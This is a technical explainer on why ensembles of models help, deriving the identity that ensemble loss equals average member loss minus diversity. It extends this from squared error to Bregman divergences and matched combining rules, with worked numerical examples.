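# Ensemble risk as average member risk minus diversity, and when ensembles help

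## Ensembles, losses and risk

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that all predict the same thing, together with a combining rule that turns their predictions into one. Practitioners have built ensembles for decades because the combined prediction is often better than a typical member's. For many ways of scoring predictions, the ensemble's error exactly equals the average error of its members minus a term that measures how much they disagree.

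People can form an ensemble too, with each person as a member and the mean of their guesses as the combining rule. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton described in *Nature* a competition at an English livestock show, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton analysed 787 cards and reported a median guess of 1,207 lb, 9 lb above the true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and corrected the median to 1,208 lb and the weight to 1,197 lb. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, repeat the old figures. Galton preferred the median, which was 11 lb too high by the corrected figures. The mean of all the guesses matched the ox's weight to the pound, although the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb.

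The standard machine-learning example is the random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree sorts each case through a series of questions about its features, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000, and makes a prediction at the end of the branch. A single deep tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A random forest trains many trees, each on its own random sample of the training cases, and chooses each question using only a random subset of the features. According to *Ensembles*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn, this randomness partly decouples the trees' errors, so some of them cancel when the trees' predictions are averaged.

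Ensembles are widely used on tabular data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular datasets. An ensemble of several kinds performed best, and even a single kind of model usually did best as an ensemble of differently tuned versions.

### Making members differ and combining them

Five identical copies of a model give the same answer as one, so every method for building an ensemble includes a way to make its members differ. Bagging trains each member on cases drawn at random with replacement, so some cases repeat and others are left out. Random forests also choose features at random. Neural networks start training from random weights, and copies with different starting weights usually make partly different errors even when trained on identical data; a set of such copies is called a deep ensemble. An ensemble can also combine different kinds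 of model, such as a forest and a neural network.

The first few of these methods produce a homogeneous ensemble, whose members share a model family and training procedure and differ only by chance. Members from different families can differ systematically, and some may be better than others. Boosting differs from both because it trains members in sequence and focuses each on the cases earlier ones got wrong.

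Most ensembles in practice use one of three combining rules. The mean averages the members' numerical predictions or probabilities. The product rule multiplies the probabilities the members give each class, takes the nth root for n members, and rescales the results to sum to one. Voting counts only the class to which each member gives the highest probability. The table applies all three rules to a scikit-learn example with three members and three classes.

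| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Member B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Member C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Product rule | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Votes | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All three rules pick class 2, though with different confidence. They can also disagree. For example, in a two-class problem, three members might give class 1 probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Class 1 wins the vote two to one because the vote ignores how sure each member is, but its mean probability is only 0.37, so the mean picks class 2.

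Averaging needs numbers on a meaningful scale. As Dietrich and List point out, nobody can average the grades A, B and C. If an ensemble's members output only labels, the ensemble has to combine them by voting. People often confuse two kinds of vote. A strict majority vote requires more than half the members to agree and otherwise gives no answer, while a plurality vote takes the most common label.

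### Loss, risk and convexity

Whether a combined prediction is better depends on how one keeps score. A loss is the penalty for one prediction once the truth is known. Three losses matter most:

- Squared error is the square of the miss. A contestant who wrote 1,207 lb for the 1,197 lb ox has a loss of 10² = 100.
- Cross-entropy, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave rain 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if it rains, and one who gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.
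- The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Twelve wrong labels in a hundred make an error rate of 0.12.

Risk is the expected loss over the data that the model will meet. Suppose it rains on 80% of days and a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 every morning. The log loss is 0.22 on rainy days and 1.61 on dry days, so the risk is about 0.50. In practice nobody knows the risk exactly, so people estimate it by averaging the loss over test cases that the model did not train on.

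The average member risk is the mean of the members' own risks, which equals the risk of using one member chosen at random. For the single ox, this corresponds to the average squared error of the 787 cards. The mean guess equalled the true weight, to the accuracy of Galton's arithmetic, so its squared error was zero and the average squared error of the cards was the square of their standard deviation, about 3,831.

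The mean does so well under squared error because the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line (a chord) between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. For example, the curve y = x² passes through (1, 1) and (3, 9). Halfway between them, at x = 2, the chord is at height 5 and the curve is at height 4. The x-values can represent errors in members' guesses. If one member guesses 1 too high and another guesses 3 too high, their average loss is 5, but their mean guess is 2 too high and its loss is 4.

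Cross-entropy is also convex, so the loss of the mean probability is never higher than the members' average loss. If two members give the true outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their losses are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92, while the mean probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. This guarantee doesn't hold for labels scored by the 0/1 loss, where a majority vote can be wrong more often than its members are on average.

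### Bias, variance and noise

A second way of taking a loss apart concerns one model at a time. Imagine drawing training set after training set from the same source and training the model afresh on each. At any given input its predictions would scatter. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, set out how the expected squared error at that input divides up. The outcome itself may vary from case to case even when the input is the same, and the variance of the outcome around its own average is the noise, which no model can remove. Bias is the squared distance between the model's average prediction, taken over all the training sets, and the average outcome. Variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average. The parts add up exactly:

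expected squared error = noise + bias + variance

In symbols, let Y be the outcome and y* its average at this input, let q be the model's prediction and μ the average of q over training sets, and let E stand for an expected value:

E[(Y − q)²] = E[(Y − y*)²] + (μ − y*)² + E[(q − μ)²]

Many textbooks call the middle term "squared bias". In the usual dartboard picture, bias is the distance from the centre of the cluster of darts to the bullseye, and variance is how widely the darts spread.

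Geman and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff between bias and variance with a hundred noisy readings of a smooth curve, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and so a variance of 0.04. A model that connects the points has no bias at the observed inputs, because the noise averages out over training sets. But it reproduces the noise in its training readings, so its variance there is also 0.04 and its expected squared error on a fresh reading is 0.08. A model that ignores the data and always returns the same fixed curve has no variance. Where that curve is 0.5 away from the true one, its squared bias is 0.25 and its expected squared error is 0.29. Smoothing the data gives a model between these two, with some bias but less variance than the first.

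Averaging is another way to reduce variance. When members differ only by chance, their mean has the same bias as any one of them but a smaller variance, so bagging suits models with low bias and high variance, such as deep trees. In random forests, however, the randomness that makes the members differ sometimes raises the bias slightly, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

### The identity and its comparisons

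For a given set of members, the ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus their diversity, which is the average loss between the ensemble's prediction and each member's prediction. Diversity is never negative, and one can compute it without knowing the truth because it depends only on the predictions. For the two members who guessed 1 and 3 too high, the average loss is 5. Each is 1 away from the mean guess, so the diversity is 1 and the ensemble's loss is 4. In the ox example, the average loss and the diversity are both 3,831, so the ensemble's loss is 0.

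An ensemble's risk equals the average risk of its members minus their diversity. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this equation in the 1990s for squared error and the mean, calling it the "ambiguity decomposition". Its main modern statement is in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2023), which proves that the equation holds for all Bregman divergences if the combining rule fits the loss. This family of losses includes squared error, for which the fitting rule is the mean, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence that underlies cross-entropy, for which it is the product rule.

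Averaging the equation for ensemble risk over training runs connects it to the decomposition for single models. The expected risk of an ensemble is then the noise, plus the members' average bias, plus their average variance, minus the diversity.

Researchers now cite this result regularly. For example, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it to explain the gain from pooling several models' forecasts. Wood and colleagues remark that the older equation is "often erroneously cited as the reason why all ensembles work", although it covers only squared error when the members' predictions are averaged. More disagreement also does not necessarily reduce the ensemble's risk. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that steps which raise diversity often change bias and variance too, so the loss could rise or fall.

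The identity compares the ensemble with its average member. This is a sensible baseline when the members are interchangeable, because training one network instead of ten is in effect picking one of the ten at random. When members differ in quality, the user could pick the best one instead.

The two comparisons can point in opposite directions, as they do in the results of Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They formed groups of five from 38 language models and scored them on ten benchmarks. In the 200 groups that they had selected for diversity, the average member answered 65.5 questions in 100 correctly. A strict majority vote got 72.4 and a plurality vote 78.1. The best member, which they identified on one half of the questions and scored on the other half, got 84.7. So the plurality vote gained 12.6 points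 on one comparison and lost 6.6 on the other. Groups of similar ability that they had not selected for diversity showed the same pattern. (These are error rates, which the identity does not cover, but the choice of rival matters just as much for losses that it does cover.)

The ox contest also had a best member, the contestant who won by guessing exactly 1,197 lb. Nobody could have known beforehand which guess would be best, but a developer with test data can often tell which model is strongest.

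A single larger model is another alternative to an ensemble, since five models take roughly five times the computing of one, and the same computing might go to one larger model instead. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) proves that if loss falls with model size and training data according to certain power laws, and each model balances the two optimally, an ensemble eventually overtakes a single model trained with the same computing. In the experiments in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening one model worked better on small computing budgets and ensembling worked better on large ones when the single model's width was capped. With a much higher cap, the widest single model also beat ensembles of narrower models on large budgets.

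## Deriving the decomposition for squared error

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), Krogh and Vedelsby considered an ensemble that averages the outputs of neural networks approximating the same numerical function. They remarked that combining networks is useful only if the networks disagree on some inputs. They made this exact with an equation for squared error, which takes only school algebra to prove.

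Write q₁, q₂, …, qₘ for the predictions of m members at one input, q̄ for the mean of those predictions and y for the true value. With Σ for a sum over all the members, the equation is

(q̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error. The second is the diversity, which for squared error is the variance of the members' predictions, meaning their average squared distance from their mean.

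### The proof

Krogh and Vedelsby skipped most of the algebra to save space. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, supplied it, with the same trick that proves the bias-variance decomposition. The trick is to split each member's miss into two parts, its distance from the ensemble and the ensemble's distance from the truth:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

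(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y) + (q̄ − y)²

Now average over the members. The last term is the same for every member, so averaging leaves it alone. In the middle term the factor 2(q̄ − y) is also the same for every member and comes out in front:

(1/m) Σ (qᵢ − y)² = (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)² + 2(q̄ − y) · (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)²

Distances above and below a mean cancel, so Σ (qᵢ − q̄) = 0 and the middle term vanishes. Moving the diversity to the other side gives the equation.

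The proof makes no assumption about where the predictions came from, so the members may be biased, make the same mistakes or differ widely in quality. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) notes, in a derivation for forecasting agents, that the equation holds for every single set of forecasts. The bias-variance decomposition instead describes an average over many possible training sets. Averaging both sides of the equation over the distribution of future inputs and outcomes turns the losses into risks, so the ensemble's risk is the average member risk minus the average diversity.

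A second derivation, in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), makes it easier to see why the diversity doesn't depend on the true value y. It multiplies out the squares instead of splitting them. The members' average loss is then the mean of the qᵢ², minus 2q̄y, plus y², and the ensemble's loss is q̄² − 2q̄y + y². Subtracting the second from the first cancels the terms containing y and leaves the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the variance of the qᵢ. This variance divides by m. Many statistics programs divide by m − 1 by default, which makes the equation fail.

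### A worked example

Suppose three members predict 8, 11 and 14, and the truth is 10. The members miss by 2, 1 and 4, so their losses are 4, 1 and 16, and the average loss is 7. The mean prediction is 11, and the members lie 3, 0 and 3 away from it, so the diversity is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The ensemble misses by 1, so its loss is 1, which equals the average loss minus the diversity, 7 − 6.

If the truth is 14 instead, the members' losses are 36, 9 and 0, and their average is 15. The diversity is still 6 because the predictions have not changed. The ensemble's loss is 15 − 6 = 9.

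In both cases the ensemble's loss is exactly 6 lower than the average member's loss. We can compute this difference from the predictions alone, but we need the true value to know whether the ensemble's loss is 1 or 9. Diversity measures how much the ensemble improves on its average member, so it gives no estimate of how far the ensemble is from the right answer.

### Unequal weights

Krogh and Vedelsby stated the result for a weighted average, with each weight expressing how much one believes in a network. The weights wᵢ are positive and sum to one, and the ensemble predicts q̄ = Σ wᵢqᵢ. The equation becomes

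(q̄ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − q̄)²

The proof is the same as before, except that the middle term now contains Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − q̄), which equals q̄ − q̄ = 0 because the weights sum to one. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof line by line. In the example with truth 10, giving the first member a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each moves the ensemble's prediction to 10.25. The weighted average loss is 6.25 and the diversity is 6.1875, so the ensemble's loss is 6.25 − 6.1875 = 0.0625.

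The decomposition holds whenever the weights sum to one, but diversity is guaranteed to be non-negative only if every weight is also non-negative. A regression that fits the weights to data can easily return a negative one. For example, if two members predict 8 and 11 and have weights of 2 and −1, the combined prediction is 5. If the truth is 10, the weighted average loss is 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7 and the ensemble's loss is 25, so the diversity is −18. The decomposition still holds, but the ensemble's loss is far higher than the members' losses of 4 and 1.

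### When diversity is positive

If no weight is negative, diversity at one input is a weighted sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if every member with non-zero weight makes the same prediction. The ensemble's risk is therefore strictly below the average member risk exactly when at least two members with non-zero weight make different predictions on inputs that occur with positive probability. Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, state that the two risks are equal only when all the members predict the same or one member holds all the weight.

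The positive-probability condition excludes disagreement on inputs that never occur. For example, two models of house prices might differ only on houses with more than fifty rooms. If users never price such a house, the diversity is zero and the ensemble has the same risk as either model.

Two neural networks trained from different random starts will nearly always disagree on some inputs, so averaging their predictions will nearly always give a lower risk than the average member's. The size of the diversity is more informative, because it equals the reduction in risk. If three members predict 8, 11 and 14 on one input in ten and agree on the rest, the diversity over all inputs is 0.6, so the ensemble's risk is 0.6 lower than the average member's.

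Diversity also has a form that leaves out the ensemble's prediction and compares the members directly with each other:

diversity = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ(qᵢ − qⱼ)²

Expanding the square shows this. The two squared terms each sum to Σ wᵢqᵢ² and the cross term sums to −2q̄², so half the total is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, as before. Diversity is therefore half the expected squared difference between two members drawn at random with replacement. With equal weights, it is the sum of the squared differences over all distinct pairs, divided by m². In the example, the pairs differ by 3, 3 and 6, so diversity is (9 + 9 + 36)/9 = 6.

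For two equally weighted members the formula shrinks to a quarter of their squared difference. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, run this version backwards. They wanted to know how much two models would disagree if separate teams trained them on separate samples of the same data. Solving the equation for the disagreement D gives

D = 2 × (risk of model 1 + risk of model 2 − 2 × risk of their average)

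Bounding D does not require building the averaged model. If each model has a risk of 5.0, and we can show that averaging them could not bring the risk below 4.9, then D is at most 2 × (10 − 9.8) = 0.4. Even if both models are poor, their predictions must be close on average. Eaton and colleagues apply the argument to stacking, which trains k models independently and fits a regression on their predictions. The expected disagreement between two such ensembles is at most four times the drop in risk from doubling k, which a team can estimate on held-out data.

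### What does not follow

The equation does not guarantee that the ensemble will do as well as its best member. When the truth was 14, the third member was exactly right and the ensemble had a loss of 9. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that one member may beat the ensemble on a particular case. They compare the ensemble with a randomly chosen member because, they argue, nobody can identify the best one. That is true at a single input but often false over a whole test set.

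Because diversity is subtracted, increasing it lowers the ensemble's loss if the average member loss stays the same. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!" straight after a sentence that made the improvement conditional on not increasing the individual errors. That condition is hard to meet, because moving a member's prediction usually changes its loss too. The table varies the first example, keeping the truth at 10.

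| Predictions | Average loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 11, 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 5, 11, 17 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 8, 11, 20 | 35 | 26 | 9 |
| 5, 11, 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

In the second row, the outer members have each moved 3 further out. Diversity has risen by 18, to four times its previous value, but the average loss has also risen by 18, so the ensemble's loss is unchanged. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same effect with two members that shift in opposite directions and leave the ensemble's prediction where it was. In the third row, diversity is higher still and the ensemble is worse. The extra diversity comes with a better ensemble only in the fourth row, because the first member's move happened to bring the mean onto the true value.

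All four rows hold because the ensemble's loss depends on the members only through their mean. Spreading the members out around a fixed mean raises their average loss and their diversity by the same amount, so the ensemble's loss stays the same. The ensemble therefore improves only when diversity rises by more than the average loss does. *LoMETab* (2026) states this condition when it uses the equation to interpret ensembles trained on tabular data.

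Some researchers therefore use "diversity" to mean something other than the spread of the predictions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a study of forecasts pooled from 15 language models, Douven (2026) uses it to mean that the members' errors are only weakly correlated. Weakly correlated errors seem the better target for anyone building an ensemble, although measuring the correlation requires knowing the outcomes, whereas measuring the variance of the predictions does not.

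Wood and colleagues complain that people cite this result to explain ensembles it does not cover. Even with squared error, the guarantee fails if the median replaces the mean. Suppose three members predict 8, 8 and 14 when the truth is 14. The median is 8 and its loss is 36, while the members' average loss is only 24, so this ensemble does worse than a randomly picked member does on average. The mean prediction of 10 has a loss of 16. Krogh and Vedelsby's theorem therefore does not explain improvements from taking a median or a vote.

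### What Krogh and Vedelsby used it for

The original paper covers the equation in less than a page and devotes the rest to uses of the diversity term, which does not depend on labels. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect, so one can estimate this term as precisely as one likes.

Krogh and Vedelsby used the decomposition to estimate the ensemble's risk without setting aside a common test set. They trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples and tested each network on 40 examples held back from its training. The average of the five test errors minus the diversity was close to the ensemble's true risk. They had also conjectured that training on different subsets would raise diversity more than it raised the members' errors, but the evidence for that was thin. Ensembles that held back 40 examples per network did only as well as ensembles that held back none,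 and in other set-ups holding back examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

They also used the equation to choose the weights. For fixed networks, the ensemble's risk is a quadratic function of the weights, so a standard optimiser can find the best ones. It needs estimates of each network's risk and of the correlations between the networks' outputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. Some networks may get a weight of zero, either because they are poor or because the others make them redundant. In the square-wave experiment, the optimised weights clearly beat equal ones.

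The last use was active learning, in which the training procedure chooses the examples that someone should label next. The ensemble's loss cannot be negative, so the members' average loss is always at least as large as their diversity. In the example, the average loss is at least 6 whatever the true value is. Strong disagreement at an input therefore means that the members' average loss there is large, but members that agree may all share one mistake. Starting from a single labelled example, Krogh and Vedelsby repeatedly drew 800 random inputs and added the one on which five networks disagreed most. The ensembles learned the square wave better this way than from randomly chosen examples, and their results varied less from run to run.

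## Matching the combining rule to the loss

The squared-error proof works because deviations above and below the mean cancel. Under another loss, the mean usually leaves a remainder that depends on the true value, so the identity no longer holds. For one large family of losses, a different kind of average, which Wood and colleagues call the centroid combiner, removes the remainder. To use the identity, one therefore has to know which average matches the loss, and how much of the guarantee remains when an ensemble uses a different one.

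### Bregman divergences

The losses in this family are the Bregman divergences, which the mathematician Lev Bregman introduced in 1967. Each comes from a strictly convex function φ, its generator. Picture the graph of φ and the straight line that touches it at the prediction q. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangent everywhere except at the point of contact. The loss is the height of the curve above the tangent at the true value y:

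B(y, q) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q)

Here φ′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. The loss is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. If the prediction is a list of numbers, such as probabilities for several classes, φ′ is a list of slopes, and the product in the last term means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

The generator φ(q) = q² gives squared error. For a prediction of 0.3 and a true value of 1, the curve has height 1 at the true value, and the tangent drawn at the prediction has height 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.51 there. The gap is 0.49, which is the squared error (1 − 0.3)².

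For the probability q of a yes-or-no event, the generator φ(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

B(y, q) = y ln(y/q) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − q))

Once we know the outcome, y is either 1 or 0, and the formula reduces to the log loss. If y is a probability, cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the prediction, so an ensemble's advantage over its members is the same under both.

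Most Bregman divergences are not symmetric. For example, the KL divergence is 0.51 when the true probability is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.9, but 0.37 if the two values are swapped. The order of the arguments therefore matters, and the truth comes first.

### The general identity

The centroid combiner averages slopes instead of predictions. It computes φ′ for each member's prediction, takes the mean, and returns the prediction q̄ that has this mean slope:

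φ′(q̄) = (1/m) Σ φ′(qᵢ)

The slope of a strictly convex function always rises, so only one prediction can have a given slope. For squared error, the slope at a prediction q is 2q, so averaging slopes is the same as averaging predictions. Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, describe the rule as an ordinary mean in a second coordinate system, the "dual space". The rule converts each prediction into these coordinates, averages the converted values and converts the result back.

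With this rule, every Bregman divergence satisfies

B(y, q̄) = (1/m) Σ B(y, qᵢ) − (1/m) Σ B(q̄, qᵢ)

The proof starts from a fact about any three points, which one can check by writing out the definition of B and cancelling terms:

B(y, qᵢ) = B(y, q̄) + B(q̄, qᵢ) + (y − q̄)(φ′(q̄) − φ′(qᵢ))

Averaging over the members leaves B(y, q̄) unchanged, since it is the same for all of them. The last term averages to (y − q̄) times a second factor, φ′(q̄) minus the mean of the members' slopes. That factor is zero by the choice of q̄, so moving the diversity to the other side gives the identity. For squared error, the last term is 2(y − q̄)(q̄ − qᵢ), the same middle term as in the earlier proof. The argument also works for unequal weights that sum to one, if the rule uses the same weights to average the slopes.

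The diversity term is the members' average loss when the ensemble's prediction replaces the truth. It is never negative and doesn't depend on y. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ensemble's prediction must be the first argument, where the truth would go. Swapping the arguments gives a different number, so the equation fails.

Wood and colleagues define the centroid combiner as the prediction with the smallest average loss to the members, and the identity shows that the two definitions agree. If any candidate prediction z replaces y, the average loss between z and the members is B(z, q̄) plus the diversity. The diversity does not depend on z, so this sum is smallest when z = q̄.

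The theorem builds on earlier work on single models. In a 2013 note, now public as *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025), David Pfau showed that expected loss splits into noise, bias and variance for all Bregman divergences. Wood and colleagues extended this result to ensembles.

### Four losses and their combining rules

The table gives the fitting rule and the diversity for four losses. The diversity column simplifies the average of B(q̄, qᵢ) in each case.

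| Loss | Penalty for truth y and prediction q | What the rule averages | Combining rule | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (y − q)² | Predictions | Arithmetic mean | Variance of the predictions |
| Kullback–Leibler or cross-entropy | Sum over classes of y ln(y/q) | Log probabilities, or log-odds for two classes | Product rule | −ln Z, where Z is the sum over classes of the members' geometric mean probabilities |
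| Poisson | y ln(y/q) − y + q | Logarithms of predictions | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean minus geometric mean |
| Itakura–Saito | y/q − ln(y/q) − 1 | Reciprocals of predictions | Harmonic mean | Logarithm of the ratio of geometric to harmonic mean |

The Poisson loss suits counts, such as the number of calls a helpline will receive. The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of truth to prediction, so a prediction of twice the true value gives the same loss at any scale. Engineers use it to compare the power of audio signals across frequencies.

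Suppose two members predict 4 and 16. Under squared error the ensemble should predict 10, and the diversity is 36. Under the Poisson loss it should predict 8, and the diversity is 2. Under Itakura–Saito it should predict 6.4, and the diversity is 0.22. These diversities can't be meaningfully compared because each is in the units of its own loss. The identity holds however the members were trained, so the combining rule has to match the loss that scores the final predictions, even if the developers trained with a different one.

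### Averaging log-odds

Wood and colleagues illustrate the cross-entropy case with two members that assign probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97 to an event. The slope of the generator is the log-odds of the event, ln(q/(1 − q)). The members' log-odds are 0.847 and 3.476. Their mean, 2.162, converts back to a probability of 0.897, whereas the mean of the two probabilities is 0.835.

The table shows the log loss of each prediction for both outcomes. Some gains differ by 0.001 from the difference between the entries because of rounding.

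| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two members | 0.194 | 2.355 |
| Averaged log-odds (0.897) | 0.109 | 2.271 |
| Gain from averaging log-odds | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Averaged probabilities (0.835) | 0.180 | 1.802 |
| Gain from averaging probabilities | 0.013 | 0.553 |

Averaging log-odds lowers the loss by 0.085 whether or not the event happens, so we know the gain in advance. The gain from averaging probabilities is more than forty times as large for one outcome as for the other.

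The product rule gives the same answer as averaging log-odds and makes it easier to see where the constant comes from. The geometric mean of the members' probabilities is 0.824 for the event and 0.095 for its absence. The negative logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the negative logarithms, so scoring these two numbers with log loss gives exactly the members' average loss. The product rule divides both numbers by their sum, 0.919, so that they sum to one. This lowers the loss by −ln 0.919 = 0.085 whether or not the event occurs, and it accounts for all of the ensemble's advantage. If the members agreed completely, the geometric means would already sum to one and rescaling would not change the loss.

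The rescaling also matters for the theory, as Wood and colleagues explain in an appendix. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be written as a function of all k class probabilities or of only k − 1 of them, since the last follows from the rest. Both versions give the same losses, but averaging the slopes of the longer version gives the unscaled geometric means, which do not sum to 1 unless the members agree. The shorter version gives the product rule directly.

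Neural network classifiers usually compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, then exponentiate and rescale the logits to get probabilities. Averaging the members' logits gives the same result as applying the product rule to their probabilities. Many ensembles average logits, so the combining rule that matches cross-entropy is common in practice, even among people unfamiliar with centroids.

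### The Jensen gap

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* notes that deep ensembles more often average their members' probabilities. This rule does not match cross-entropy, but it never does worse than the average member, because log loss is convex and Jensen's inequality applies to every convex loss. The Jensen gap is the average member loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction.

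Under squared error the Jensen gap is exactly the diversity. Under log loss, Wood and colleagues show that it equals

ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

where both means are of the probabilities that the members gave to the class that occurred. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean of the same numbers, so the gap is never negative. In the example it is ln(0.835/0.824) = 0.013 if the event happens and ln(0.165/0.095) = 0.553 if it does not. Wood and colleagues keep the word "diversity" for quantities that don't depend on the label, so they call this one a "dependency" term. In their decomposition of an ensemble's risk into bias and variance, it takes the place that diversity has under the product rule.

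Because the gap depends on the label, Krogh and Vedelsby's method of estimating diversity precisely from unlabelled inputs does not work here. The expected gain also varies with how often the event occurs, even when the two members disagree by the same amount. If events like the one in the example happen 70% of the time, averaging the two probabilities gains 0.175 on average, but if they happen 97% of the time, it gains only 0.029.

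*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* states that the gap is zero if and only if all the members make the same prediction. That is true of a loss that is strictly convex in the whole prediction, such as squared error summed over the classes. Log loss uses only the probability of the class that occurred, so averaging the members' probabilities gains nothing when they agree on that one number. Suppose two members give three classes the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and class 1 occurs. The mean also gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, so it gains nothing. The product rule raises that probability to 0.556, which puts the log loss 0.105 below the members' average. If class 2 or 3 occurred, the product rule would gain the same 0.105, but the mean would gain 0.223.

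The same pattern appears with counts. The Poisson loss is convex in the prediction, so averaging predicted counts never does worse than the average member. The gain over the average member is the true count multiplied by ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean). For predictions of 4 and 16, this is 0.223 per unit of the true count, so the gain is zero when the true count is zero and about 4.5 when it is 20. Combining the same predictions by their geometric mean gains 2 whatever the true count is.

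### When the rule does not fit

If the combining rule doesn't match the loss, the exact identity between ensemble risk and average member risk minus diversity no longer holds. If the loss is also not convex in the prediction, Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to the mean prediction, and the ensemble may do worse than its average member.

Under Itakura–Saito loss, the arithmetic mean of the predictions can have a higher loss than the members have on average. If the true value is 1 and two members predict 4 and 16, their losses are 0.636 and 1.835, which average 1.236. The arithmetic mean of the predictions is 10, which has a loss of 1.403. The harmonic mean is 6.4, which has a loss of 1.013, lower than the average by exactly the diversity of 0.223. The arithmetic mean does worse because the loss is concave in the prediction once the prediction exceeds twice the true value, which reverses Jensen's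 inequality. Whenever all the members predict more than twice the true value and do not all agree, the arithmetic mean has a higher loss than the members' average loss.

Convexity of the loss guarantees that the mean prediction does no worse than the average member, but this guarantee does not extend to other averages. Probability forecasters often report the Brier score, which is squared error applied to a probability, alongside log loss. The combining rule that matches the Brier score is the mean probability. Take the members with 0.70 and 0.97 again and suppose the event doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.490 and 0.941, which average 0.715. The mean probability scores 0.697. Averaging the log-odds gives a score of 0.804, which is worse than the average member, even though the same prediction beats the average member under log loss. No single rule matches both scores, so when a paper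 reports both for the same ensemble, the exact identity can hold for at most one of them.

### Which losses have an exact identity

Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that for most of the remaining losses, no combining rule produces an exact, label-free gain. The theorem concerns "clean" bias-variance decompositions, in which the expected loss is the sum of noise, bias and variance, the variance doesn't depend on the labels, and the bias is the loss between one central label and one central prediction.

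Heskes assumes that the loss is continuous, never negative, and zero exactly when the prediction equals the label. Under these conditions, a loss with a clean decomposition must be a Bregman divergence, possibly after the same invertible function is applied to both the label and the prediction. For example, the squared difference between the logarithms of the label and the prediction is squared error on a log scale, so the matching combining rule is the geometric mean.

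This result about training runs also applies to ensembles because, as Wood and colleagues observe, a "training run" can be a random draw from a fixed pool of models. The expected loss is then the average member loss, the variance is the diversity, and the decomposition becomes the ensemble identity. Heskes's proof requires only two predictions and one label, which amount to an ensemble of two weighted members.

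The proof moves the two predictions very slightly, in such a way that the central prediction stays where it was. The loss of the central prediction then stays the same for every possible label. So the members' average loss and their diversity must change by equal amounts, again for every label. Heskes shows that this is possible only if label and prediction interact through a product:

loss = h₁(q) · h₂(y) + (a term in q alone) + (a term in y alone)

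Squared error, (q − y)², expands into the product −2qy, which involves both the prediction q and the target y, and the terms q² and y², which each involve only one of them. For a loss with this structure, requiring it to be zero only when the prediction is right forces the terms other than the product into the Bregman form.

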